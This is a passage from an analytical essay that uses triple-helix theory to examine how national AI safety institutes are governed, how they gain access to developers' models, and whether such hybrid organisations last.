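| People from all three spheres | Yes. Leaders come from companies, Oxford and the prime minister's office. | Yes in 2024, partly in 2026. The latest two heads came from a non-profit, government and a university. |
| Resources from more than one sphere | Partly. The state pays the running costs, while developers lend models and some fund outside research. | Partly. The state pays, while developers lend models and consortium members help in kind. |
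| Shared governance | No. It is a directorate of a ministry. | No. It belongs to NIST, and its leaders also report to the White House. |
| Functions borrowed from another sphere | Yes. It tests products, publishes research and supports academics. | Yes, but less so since it stopped publishing its reports. |
| A joint product that each sphere wants | Mostly. All three want the research and tools, but academics gain less from confidential tests. | Partly. Government and companies want its work, and universities have less to gain. |

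### Institutes closer to universities and laboratories

In Singapore, a university plays a larger part. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, is responsible for policy and relations with other countries. The Digital Trust Centre, hosted by Nanyang Technological University, is responsible for the technical work. The centre's *About Us* page describes the centre as the institute's home.

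The centre's money comes from a $50 million public grant that began in October 2022, well before the institute existed. But the centre's purpose resembles that of a triple-helix hybrid. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre encourages academics and companies to develop products together, lets businesses try out technology for sharing data, and aims to train 100 researchers. The institute also tests how well models work in different languages, sometimes with other countries' institutes. Companies seem to be users and partners with no formal share in control, so Singapore still doesn't combine all three spheres in its governance.

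South Korea placed its AI safety institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research institute. The safety institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, is a professor at Seoul Women's University, and his term as director runs until November 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). The first staff were eight people on loan from ETRI (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). Kim planned for about 30 staff, but in September 2026 Edaily found that only six were doing technical evaluations.

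A consortium of Korean companies, universities and research institutes surrounds this small core. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* shows the consortium giving the government information and advice, and receiving policy direction in return. The exchange between the spheres is structured, but the government has the final say. Developers can also work with the institute outside the consortium. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, reported that the institute and OpenAI signed a cooperation agreement in June 2026.

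ETRI, which hosts South Korea's AI safety institute, has joined one of five national teams building large AI models for the country, so it is helping to develop the kind of system that the institute evaluates. This is an obvious conflict of interest for an evaluator, even though the institute and its host are both public bodies. Triple-helix theorists might still welcome it as a mixing of roles.

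Canada's institute sits in the federal government but runs part of its research through CIFAR, which gives academics an established way to take part. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub with universities and other research bodies as spokes. On paper, this makes universities part of the institute, but the hub is a government ministry, and the members of such a network can easily end up only receiving grants.

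France's institute, INESIA, announced in January 2025, links four existing bodies without creating a new organisation. They are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a testing laboratory and a team of state experts on digital platforms. Inria brings strong academic ties, but all four are public bodies and two government departments steer them. Japan's institute belongs to a government agency, but its first director, Akiko Murakami, brought some industrial experience from the insurance company Sompo Japan.

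| Institute | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Partial hybrid | A university hosts the technical work, but public funders pay for it. |
| South Korea | Partial hybrid | A professor leads it and a consortium advises, but the government directs policy. |
| India | Partial hybrid in design | Universities are spokes of a government hub. |
| Canada | Weak partial hybrid | A research organisation outside government runs part of the programme. |
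| France | Government network | State bodies cooperate under two government departments. |
| Japan | Government body | A state agency hosts it, and it planned no research of its own. |

### What universities contribute

The university is the weakest of the three spheres in most AI safety institutes, although Etzkowitz gave it a leading role in innovation. In Britain, universities mostly supply people and receive grants. Summerfield works at both Oxford and UK AISI, but this does not make Oxford a partner in running the institute. The professors who advise the Alignment Project are there for their own expertise, and no university appears among the project's backers.

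The grants produce some collaboration. UK AISI's staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final decision, and 60 of them received money. Among the recipients, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. Still, a university that takes a grant has no more say in the institute than it has in any other research funder.

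Universities joined the American consortium as institutions, since NIST does not admit individuals, and each member must name everyone who works on its behalf. But some universities signed up through a single unit, such as American University's business school or a Purdue laboratory that studies AI governance. This kind of membership commits the unit more than the university. Singapore is the only country where a university clearly houses the institute's technical work.

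The reason may be who has the knowledge. Compton could propose building companies on MIT's research because MIT had research that companies lacked. In advanced AI, the developers have the most capable models and most of the computing power needed to study them. An institute that wants expertise gains more from hiring a professor than from an agreement with the professor's university.

### Where do the non-profit evaluators belong?

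Several organisations that test AI models are neither companies, universities nor parts of government. The best known is METR, which evaluates what advanced models can do and grew out of the non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI and before joining the US institute. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research were early members of the American consortium. Redwood's head also advises Britain's Alignment Project, whose grant recipients include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

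A fourth helix for civil society would include these organisations, at least if non-governmental organisations count as civil society. But the fourth helix was meant to bring in the wider public, whom METR's specialists do not represent. The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which also joined the American consortium, are much closer to that purpose. We learn little about what METR or a trade union body contributes to an AI safety institute by putting both in the same category.

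Legal form is a poor guide to where these organisations belong. MITRE is a non-profit too, but few people would count Chris Fall's time there as experience in civil society. It seems more sensible to sort the organisations by what they do. METR and Apollo Research produce knowledge about AI models, so in the theory's terms they are closest to the university sphere, though they have no students and have much closer ties to developers than universities do. Some of these organisations are also intermediaries, because they pass methods and people between developers and the state. The unions and campaign groups belong in a fourth helix, if there is one.

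This classification brings the institutes slightly closer to meeting the first criterion, since staff from non-profit laboratories would count as people from the knowledge-producing sphere. It does not bring them closer to shared governance, because unions and campaign groups joined the American consortium under the same kind of agreement as everyone else, and adding a fourth helix to the model would not have given them more control over the consortium.

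### Hybrids or government laboratories?

The theory's founders accept the university transfer office as a hybrid, although the university runs it. Defenders of the hybrid label can argue that being run by the government should not disqualify UK AISI either. Its staff have worked in all three spheres, some of its backers are companies, and it does academic research on products that only industry can build. Its leaders say they designed it "like a startup in the government".

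The case against calling the institutes hybrids is that they need the state to exist but not the companies. UK AISI would lose a grants programme and carry on if companies stopped funding the Alignment Project, but it would not exist without state money. NIST has worked with industry on measurement and standards for more than a century, and that work can be explained without a theory of hybrids. Government laboratories routinely hire scientists from companies, give grants to universities and sign research agreements. On this view, "hybrid" adds little to the description of a state laboratory with ties to companies and universities.

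This second argument is persuasive about money but leaves out access to models. Without developers' cooperation, UK AISI could test only systems already available, and would lose the early warning that is a large part of its value to ministers. It could not replace a developer the way an ordinary laboratory can usually replace a contractor, because only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

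UK AISI is therefore best described as a partial hybrid. Its people and functions fit the definition well, but it has no shared governance. The US institute nearly fit the same description in 2024. Since then, its leadership has become much less mixed, it has stopped publishing its reports, and NIST has given its consortium other aims. It is now closer to an ordinary government laboratory, though it still needs developers to lend it their models.

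## What changes when the industrial partners are rivals under test?

A university transfer office and the company that licenses its patent both want the invention to work and sell. An AI safety institute and a developer have no such common interest in a test's result. If the institute's staff find that a model would help someone build a weapon, they have done their job well but given the developer a problem, possibly just before a launch, and the developer's competitors may welcome the finding.

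An AI safety institute evaluates the products of partners that compete with each other. Some partners of ordinary hybrids also compete, but a technology transfer office that licenses a patent to one firm and not another doesn't then evaluate both firms' products. This difference causes three problems.

One change is that the partner is also the subject of the test. The results can suffer even if everyone acts in good faith, because the developer decides which version of the model to hand over, when, and for how long, and testers often need its help to get the best out of the model. An institute that wants access to the next model also has a reason to be tactful about this one.

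The partners also keep secrets from each other. OpenAI would not show Google an unreleased model, yet both show theirs to the same small group of officials, who learn how close each company is to a release and where its model is weak. Triple-helix theorists like people to move between spheres because they carry ideas with them, but when the partners are rivals, those ideas may include trade secrets. Collin Burns, whom the US government removed as the institute's director after four days, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave up shares in Anthropic to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That removed a financial interest, but he would still have known whatever he had learned at the two companies.

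Institutes can also share results with each other. In June 2024 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the US institute, as MeriTalk reported. The US institute then had no agreement with Anthropic.

Finally, a finding about one developer's model can help its rivals. If testers discover a prompt that gets past OpenAI's safeguards, it may well work on other companies' models too, and those companies could fix the flaw without having lent the testers anything. A bad result for OpenAI, if published, might also win them customers. Confidentiality protects the developers' secrets, but it prevents the rest of the industry from learning much of what it could from the tests.

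### The access agreements

The US institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It would do research with both companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

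NIST presented these agreements as building on President Biden's executive order on AI and on promises developers had made to his administration. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

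| Agreement | Partners | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Access before and after release, joint research, feedback on safety |
| Updated by May 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Changed to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tests before and after release, joint research, support for classified testing |

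All of this is voluntary, and at least one release has gone ahead after adverse findings. In May 2026 the institute still had no permanent legal basis, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have provided one. The administration was considering a compulsory review of new models at the time, so developers may have signed partly with that in mind.

By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers had much less work to do to get past refusals. But a model without safeguards is also the most dangerous version if it is leaked or stolen, so sharing it is riskier for the developer.

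The May agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, though NIST's wording only allows for it. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. Classification keeps out competitors and nearly all academics, and some of the developer's own staff may lack the clearance to see the exact questions their model answered.

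Neither NIST nor the developers appear to have published the text of any of these agreements. The public has only the announcements, and NIST later removed the May 2026 one from its website. The announcements do not specify how long access lasts, whether a developer can read or block a report before publication, or what officials may do with knowledge gained from one company's model when they test another's. Rivals probably care most about that last term. NIST could publish a standard version of it without revealing anything about a particular model.

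### Why would a developer join?

An example with invented numbers shows why rivals might fail to cooperate even when testing is good for all of them. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to give an institute access to their models. A developer that gives access loses 4 points through staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. Each developer also gains 3 points for every developer that gives access, perhaps because the findings prevent an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry.

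If both join, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only A joins, A gets 3 − 4 = −1, while B gets 3 without joining.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A stays out** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by staying out. If B joins, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B doesn't, A gets 0 instead of −1. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both stay out and get 0, although each would get 2 if both joined.

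If a developer also receives a private benefit worth more than 1 that it can get only by joining, joining becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. This threshold stays at 1 when there are more developers. With five, each would get 5 × 3 − 4 = 11 if all joined, but one that left would get 4 × 3 = 12. So telling a selfish developer how much the industry gains from testing will not persuade it to take part.

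The numbers don't include the rivalry itself. If A regards every unit that B gains as a loss of 0.1 to itself, the private benefit has to exceed 1.3, because A's joining also gives B a benefit of 3. But real developers face the same choice with every new model, and people who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by withdrawing it from anyone who cheats, provided they can see who is cheating. Developers know which of their rivals have signed an agreement, but they can't easily tell whether a rival has lent its best model or a weaker one.

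In practice, the private benefit is expertise, according to Microsoft. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the institutes, and the agencies they work with, as having national security knowledge that nobody else has. A company can hire excellent chemists and hackers, but it can't easily hire someone to tell it what an intelligence agency knows about terrorists' plans. This benefit is private as long as the findings go only to the developer concerned.

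Microsoft also plans to develop testing methods, datasets and workflows with NIST. Helping to design a test is valuable to a company that will later take it, if only because its engineers learn early what the testers think is important. This advantage could harm everyone else, including the public. The prospect of federal sales may be another attraction. NIST lists an agreement under which the institute will support the evaluation of AI systems that the federal government may buy, and a company whose models the institute already knows could find that evaluation easier.

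Araujo and colleagues' explanation, that a company which refuses voluntary tests risks stricter rules, fits the illustration less well than it first seems. A new law would usually bind every developer, so all of them benefit if it is avoided, and each can leave the work of preventing it to the others. In May 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expressed the hope that the federal government will take the lead in evaluating advanced models. That too would suit companies whether or not they have signed.

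A threat works better when the government can aim it at one company. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly urged Meta in June 2026 to submit its models, when OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so. The pressure on a company that stays out seems to grow as its rivals join, because the company becomes more conspicuous. This helps explain how an institute could recruit the remaining companies, but not why the first two signed.

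Government goodwill is a less dependable reward. Anthropic was one of those first two partners, yet the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic still renewed its agreement with the institute. It may have valued the testing for its own sake, or thought that leaving would make matters worse.

An institute could strengthen the incentive by giving its findings only to developers that take part, as a private club reserves benefits for its members. But if testers found a flaw that affected every company's models, a public safety body could hardly leave one company's users exposed because that company had not signed. The institutes' public purpose limits how far they can restrict the benefit to participants, a difficulty that a transfer office doesn't have.

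### Reports on Chinese models and on partners' models

The US institute publishes much more about Chinese models than about those of its partners. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an early report, criticised the Chinese developer's models for their performance, cost, security and censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, followed in November 2025. Reports on three more Chinese models had appeared by the end of July 2026, the last two after the government limited the institute's publications in June.

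NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the most detail about its method. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but the institute put the gap at about eight months. Its staff ran nine sets of questions and tasks in five subjects, then combined the scores with a technique from school testing that estimates both each student's ability and each question's difficulty.

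Much of the disagreement comes from tests that the public can't see. On a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, the institute's unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, they scored 44% and 60%. DeepSeek may have trained its model, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. The private tests may also happen to favour skills in which American models are strong. The institute chose its tests before it had the results, so it can't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards, but outsiders can't check the private results by repeating the tests.

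The reports don't read like propaganda, because they include findings favourable to Chinese models. The institute found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and possibly harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one test used 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Another test simulated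 a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These figures compare the models' abilities, not how useful they are to a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is therefore probably smaller for a criminal than the gap in the report.

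The text on Kimi K3 refers to the best American models without naming them. The report on V4 Pro names some and gives their scores on a set of hacking puzzles, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%. The US institute will evidently publish results that rank one partner above another, at least on ability and when it is comparing both with a Chinese model. But NIST's list of the institute's publications up to December 2026 includes only one report on a pre-release test of a partner's model, and that test dates from 2024. There is no public record of most of the 40 or more evaluations.

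Access explains some of this. The institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and write what it likes, while a developer that lends it an unreleased model can ask it not to publish its findings. The institute's remit, which includes comparing American systems with adversaries' systems, explains more of it. But neither would stop the institute from buying access to American models already on sale and reporting how well their safeguards work. It reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of "reference U.S. models", but customers cannot learn from its summary which of the American models blocks the fewest.

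Institutes can also publish such reports when their partners are rivals. The two institutes published their joint account of o1 in 2024, and UK AISI published its results on GPT-5.5's hacking skills in 2026. OpenAI continued to work with both institutes. The American silence about partners therefore looks more like a choice than a necessity. The agreements that could show who made that choice are unpublished.

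### DualChem and Meta's stake in Scale AI

Rivalry can also enter through a contractor. The US institute developed DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions, with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers. The two signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its specialists helped decide what the questions should cover. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

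Scale also measured how much models help people. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports that participants with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on chemistry tasks of this kind without a language model and about 48% with one. The gain is substantial, and measuring it makes DualChem more informative than a benchmark that tests only models. But the participants were not beginners, so the result is little evidence of how much a model would help a complete amateur. Models were also poor at judging how dangerous a question was, as their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'.

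Scale AI announced in 2025 that the agreement would also let developers have Scale test their models, using methods developed with the institute, and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale compared the tests to those for college applicants. An applicant who can decide which scores to send will send the good ones, and a college can treat a missing score as a bad sign only if it knows that the applicant took the test. The arrangement makes it easier for developers to take part, mostly because they can withhold unfavourable results from the institute.

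Four months after the agreement, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Fortune (2025) put the price at $14.3 billion and reported that Scale would remain independent but do much more business with Meta. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta. In December 2026 he was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

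Wang's two posts matter more than the shares. DualChem is useful only if models have never seen the questions, which is why Scale keeps data from it private. A developer that got hold of the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to refuse only those questions. Wang chairs Scale, which holds the questions, and also leads AI at Meta, so Meta's rivals might reasonably worry. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions or that DualChem favours its models. The institute could remove most of the doubt by keeping some of the questions itself and publishing the rules on who at Scale may see the rest.

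Scale's customers have already reacted to the same conflict of interest. After Meta's purchase, Google and Microsoft began moving work elsewhere because they worried about sharing data with a company tied to a competitor, according to Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists Google and OpenAI among the companies Scale's specialists serve, so Google's break with Scale was not complete.

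Scale AI has argued that the US government relies too heavily on developers to assess and disclose the risks of their own models. The criticism is fair, even though Scale sells testing services. But one developer owns nearly half of Scale's shares, so Scale is not a very convincing replacement for developers' self-assessment.

### Rivals who cooperate elsewhere

Defenders of the triple-helix comparison can reply that competitors often share organisations. Their best example is SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American chipmakers founded in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese firms. The US government, through DARPA, paid about half the cost in the early years. Member companies sat on the board and sent engineers to work together in Austin, Texas, and universities did some of the research. SEMATECH thus had the shared governance that AI safety institutes lack, even though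 its members were fierce rivals.

SEMATECH originally planned for its members to develop manufacturing processes together, but those processes were a large part of what the companies competed on. It soon shifted most of its effort to helping the firms that supplied chipmaking equipment. Every member needed better equipment, and none had to reveal how it planned to use it.

AI developers cooperate on similar terms. Microsoft works with other leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops common evaluation methods, and contributes to MLCommons, a non-profit that produces safety tests. The American consortium run by NIST and the institute's draft guidance on measuring uplift are further examples. Common methods save all the developers work without exposing anyone's product, so the SEMATECH comparison fits this part of the institutes' work well. It also suggests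 another reason for the reports on Chinese models. American developers, like SEMATECH's members, share a foreign competitor, and a report on DeepSeek does not embarrass any of them.

In September 2026, six of the companies also agreed on some common rules, signing a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, though Meta was still outside the American testing scheme in June. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, as Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’*. Microsoft, however, lends its models to both institutes. Developers seem to judge each commitment by what it demands of them. Promising to improve internal controls demands less than lending a model, but outside audits could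 raise the problem of access again. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* shows that the White House is already pressing for an outside audit.

SEMATECH is a poor guide to testing before release because its members did not hand over unreleased chips for officials to attack, and it did not tell the government whose chips were worst. NIST's work on face recognition is a much closer parallel. For more than two decades, companies have voluntarily submitted their face-recognition software to NIST, which scores it and publishes the results by name. Rivals accept this because their customers want accuracy and a high ranking helps them sell, which is a clear example of the private benefit from the illustration.

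Developers get no such simple reward from a test of dangerous abilities. A high score for hacking may impress some buyers and alarm others, and few companies would advertise a high score in chemical weapons. Safeguard tests are different, because a bank or a hospital would presumably prefer a model that is hard to misuse. If large customers asked for safeguard scores before buying, developers would have their own reason to let an institute publish them. The institutes would first need a test that developers accept as fair and that none of them can study in advance.

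## Does triple-helix theory predict which hybrids last?

Since 2024 UK AISI has remained a partial hybrid, while the US institute has become more like an ordinary government laboratory. A useful theory of hybrids should help predict which ones will change and in what direction. Triple-helix theorists have written a lot about change, but mostly in regions and whole economies, so applying their work to predict how a single organisation will change takes extra steps.

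### An endless transition

Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff call their view of change an "Endless Transition", a play on "the endless frontier", Vannevar Bush's 1945 name for basic research that the American state would fund for its own sake. They thought this was being replaced by an arrangement in which many intermediate steps connect research with its use, and they did not expect the new arrangement to settle. Even the balanced configuration is a stage that countries pass through and keep revising.

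Their reason is that people can change the rules they live under, whereas organisms in biological evolution cannot decide how the environment selects them. Companies, officials and researchers watch each other, form expectations and act on them, often with results that nobody intended. Each sphere therefore keeps altering the conditions for the other two.

Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz (1998), in *The Triple Helix as a model for innovation studies*, expect the three spheres of university, industry and government to persist because they continue to serve different functions. The theory does not extend this expectation to organisations between the spheres. Its closest thing to a rule about their survival is a remark by Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff that institutions are "expected to be reproduced as far as they have been functional hitherto", meaning that an organisation lasts while it is useful.

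Triple-helix theory's account of which hybrids last is sensible but hard to use as a forecast, because Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff hold that the parties' expectations can be judged only afterwards. If a hybrid closes, we can conclude that it had stopped being useful, and if it survives, that it was still useful. The idea of an endless transition has the same weakness, since it would fit both an institute that closed tomorrow and one that changed its name and carried on.

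### Trajectories and regimes

Leydesdorff later tried to explain why three parties should behave differently from two. In *The Triple Helix Model and the Knowledge-Based Economy*, he and Meyer start from the idea of a selection environment, a setting that favours some variants over others, as a market favours products that people will buy. Their three selection environments are wealth creation, knowledge production, and political or managerial control. These roughly match industry, university and government, although each of the three sometimes does the others' work.

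When two selection environments shape each other, they can settle into a trajectory, a path of development that becomes harder to leave with each step. The VHS video recorder and its market reinforced each other in this way. The compact disc did not disrupt this trajectory because people could not record video on it. The DVD first spread for other reasons, such as its data storage capacity, and displaced VHS only once DVDs were common.

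A third selection environment can produce a regime, a wider order in which several paths stay open and no single centre controls the outcome. Leydesdorff and Meyer illustrate this with equations. Let x be how far a technology has grown, from 0 to 1, and v the supply of new variants. One selection environment leaves v(1 − x), which shrinks as x grows. Two give v(1 − x)², a curve with one valley, where a system can settle. Three give v(1 − x)³, and if the three differ in strength, the curve can have a peak as well as a valley. From the peak, the system can return to its earlier state or move into a new regime.

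But this only works if v is constant, and Leydesdorff and Meyer define it as ax, which grows with x. With ax in place of v, two selection environments give ax(1 − x)², which has a peak at x = 1/3 and a valley at x = 1, so two parties are enough to produce the landscape that was supposed to require three. The equations are therefore better read as an illustration than a proof, and the claim about three parties needs evidence from cases.

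Leydesdorff and Meyer also allow that the third selection environment can either break up the arrangement between the other two or make it more rigid. Leydesdorff and Zawdie (2010), in *The Triple Helix Perspective of Innovation Systems*, agree, and add that any two of the three can lock together while the third disturbs them. In their Soviet example, knowledge and state control lock together, leaving the market too weak to disturb them. They also warn that an entrenched arrangement can resist change for a long time. By their count, it took more than twenty years after Boeing's 707 jet in 1957 for Airbus to adopt the same model and for it to become dominant.

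### How a pair can tip to one side

A locked pair need not remain evenly matched. To show how it might come apart, Leydesdorff and Meyer borrow a model from the natural sciences with two connected compartments that contain amounts x₁ and x₂ of the same substance. Each compartment produces the substance at a rate S and loses it at a rate a, and D is the strength of the exchange between them:

dx₁/dt = S − ax₁ + D(x₁ − x₂)

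dx₂/dt = S − ax₂ + D(x₂ − x₁)

If both compartments contain S/a, nothing changes. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that a small gap between the compartments grows at the rate 2D − a. The gap closes if D is less than a/2, and widens until one side has everything if D is more than a/2.

If S and a are both 1, any gap between the compartments halves about every 3.5 units of time when D is 0.4, and doubles in the same time when D is 0.6. At the higher value, a starting gap of 0.01 takes about 26 units to empty one compartment, and a gap of 0.001 takes about 38. Leydesdorff and Meyer note that which side wins depends on the first deviation, which may be random or come from the third environment.

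The model tips because it assumes that the substance flows towards the compartment that already has more. With ordinary diffusion, as with heat, the gap would always close. Whether the model fits a real organisation therefore depends on whether the organisation's advantages accumulate. They might in an institute that hires mostly officials, which may get better at the work that ministries want and become less attractive to researchers, leading it to hire still more officials. Nobody has measured D or a for such an organisation, and it is not obvious how to do so.

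Hungary provides a real example of leaning in different directions, though among regions rather than organisations. After the end of communist rule, the country developed three regional innovation systems instead of a national one. In the west, foreign companies moved in and influenced what universities studied, and Audi set up its own institute at a local university. The east stayed closer to the old system, which Leydesdorff and Zawdie describe as politically controlled. Budapest competed with cities like Vienna for international companies and services. The same national transition thus left one region closer to industry and another closer to the state. Geography makes this easy to explain in hindsight, but the model does not include it.

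### Can a third party keep the peace?

Ranga and Etzkowitz are more interested in how people deal with conflict. Following Simmel, they argue that triads are better than pairs at turning conflicts of interest into common aims, and that pairs are more likely to "collapse into oppositional modes".

Ranga and Etzkowitz expect a pair to fall out, which is hard to square with Leydesdorff and Meyer's argument about trajectories, where a pair locks together. The outcome plausibly depends on whether the two parties' interests are common or opposed, but in that case the number of parties explains little. An AI safety institute and a developer have both kinds of interest, since they agree that good tests are needed but disagree about which results are welcome.

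The evidence for the peacemaking triad is also thin. Ranga and Etzkowitz rely on Simmel and on the observation that skilled workers are less attached to a single employer than they used to be. They do not compare how long pairs and triads last.

### Measuring synergy

Leydesdorff's way of checking whether a place has a working triple helix uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent tosses have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. In general, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. For the three spheres, the measure is

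T = H(u) + H(i) + H(g) − H(ui) − H(ug) − H(ig) + H(uig)

Here H(u) is the uncertainty about the university, H(ui) is the uncertainty about university and industry together, and H(uig) is the uncertainty about all three. With only two variables, the corresponding sum, H(u) + H(i) − H(ui), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This sum is never negative, but T can be. Leydesdorff interprets a negative T as synergy, meaning that the three together reduce uncertainty in a way that no two of them do.

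A long list of research projects in a region might record, yes or no, whether each of three participants took part: a university, a company and a government agency. If each takes part in half of the projects, each has an entropy of 1 bit.

In one region, the three always join a project together or stay out together. Each pair then has only two possible outcomes, both in or both out, so its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of all three together is also 1 bit, so T is 3 − 3 + 1 = +1 bit.

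In another region, the university and the company decide independently, and the agency joins whenever exactly one of them has joined. Each pair now has four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits. Any two decisions determine the third, so all three together also have 2 bits. T is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit.

| Pattern | Sum for single spheres | Sum for pairs | All three together | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three always act alike | 3 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
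| Any two determine the third | 3 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Government and industry act alike, university independent | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All three independent | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

T measures how the spheres' activities depend on each other statistically, not how much the spheres cooperate, so "synergy" here does not mean working together. All three parties cooperate on half of the projects in the region that scores +1, but they never all work on the same project in the region that scores −1.

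The third row matters more for AI safety institutes. If government and industry always act together while the university acts independently, T is 0, just as it would be if all three acted independently. Anyone looking only at T would miss even the closest possible partnership between government and industry.

Researchers need many observations to calculate T. For science, they can use the addresses on published papers, which show whether the co-authors work at universities, companies or government bodies. For national economies such as those of the Netherlands and Hungary, they have used records of firms, sorted by location, technology and size. According to Leydesdorff and Zawdie, the national level added to the synergy in the Netherlands but no longer did in Hungary.

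The survival or closure of one organisation is a single observation, which is not enough to estimate a probability distribution. Researchers could calculate T each year from all the papers that UK AISI's staff have written with outsiders. This would show whether the pattern of co-authorship was changing, but the formula does not include budgets, mandates or ministers. Even for a whole system, Ranga and Etzkowitz take a negative T only as a sign of something that may settle "temporarily".

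### A hybrid that failed in Helsinki

A plant biotechnology group at the University of Helsinki offers more direct evidence about how a hybrid ends. The group started in 1990 and worked on protecting potatoes from viruses, which can cut yields by up to 80%. *Reconsidering the Mode 2 and the Triple Helix* (Tuunainen, 2002) describes how the group put a viral gene into a Finnish potato variety to make it resistant, patented the result and developed it further with a Danish plant-breeding company.

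The Finnish state encouraged all this. One public funder required the group to work with plant breeders, another insisted on industrial partners, and a third invested in the company the group founded in August 1998. The group's leader and three of her graduate students owned shares in the company while still working in the university department. The hybrid therefore combined people, money and aims from different spheres, and everyone involved had some reason to want it to succeed.

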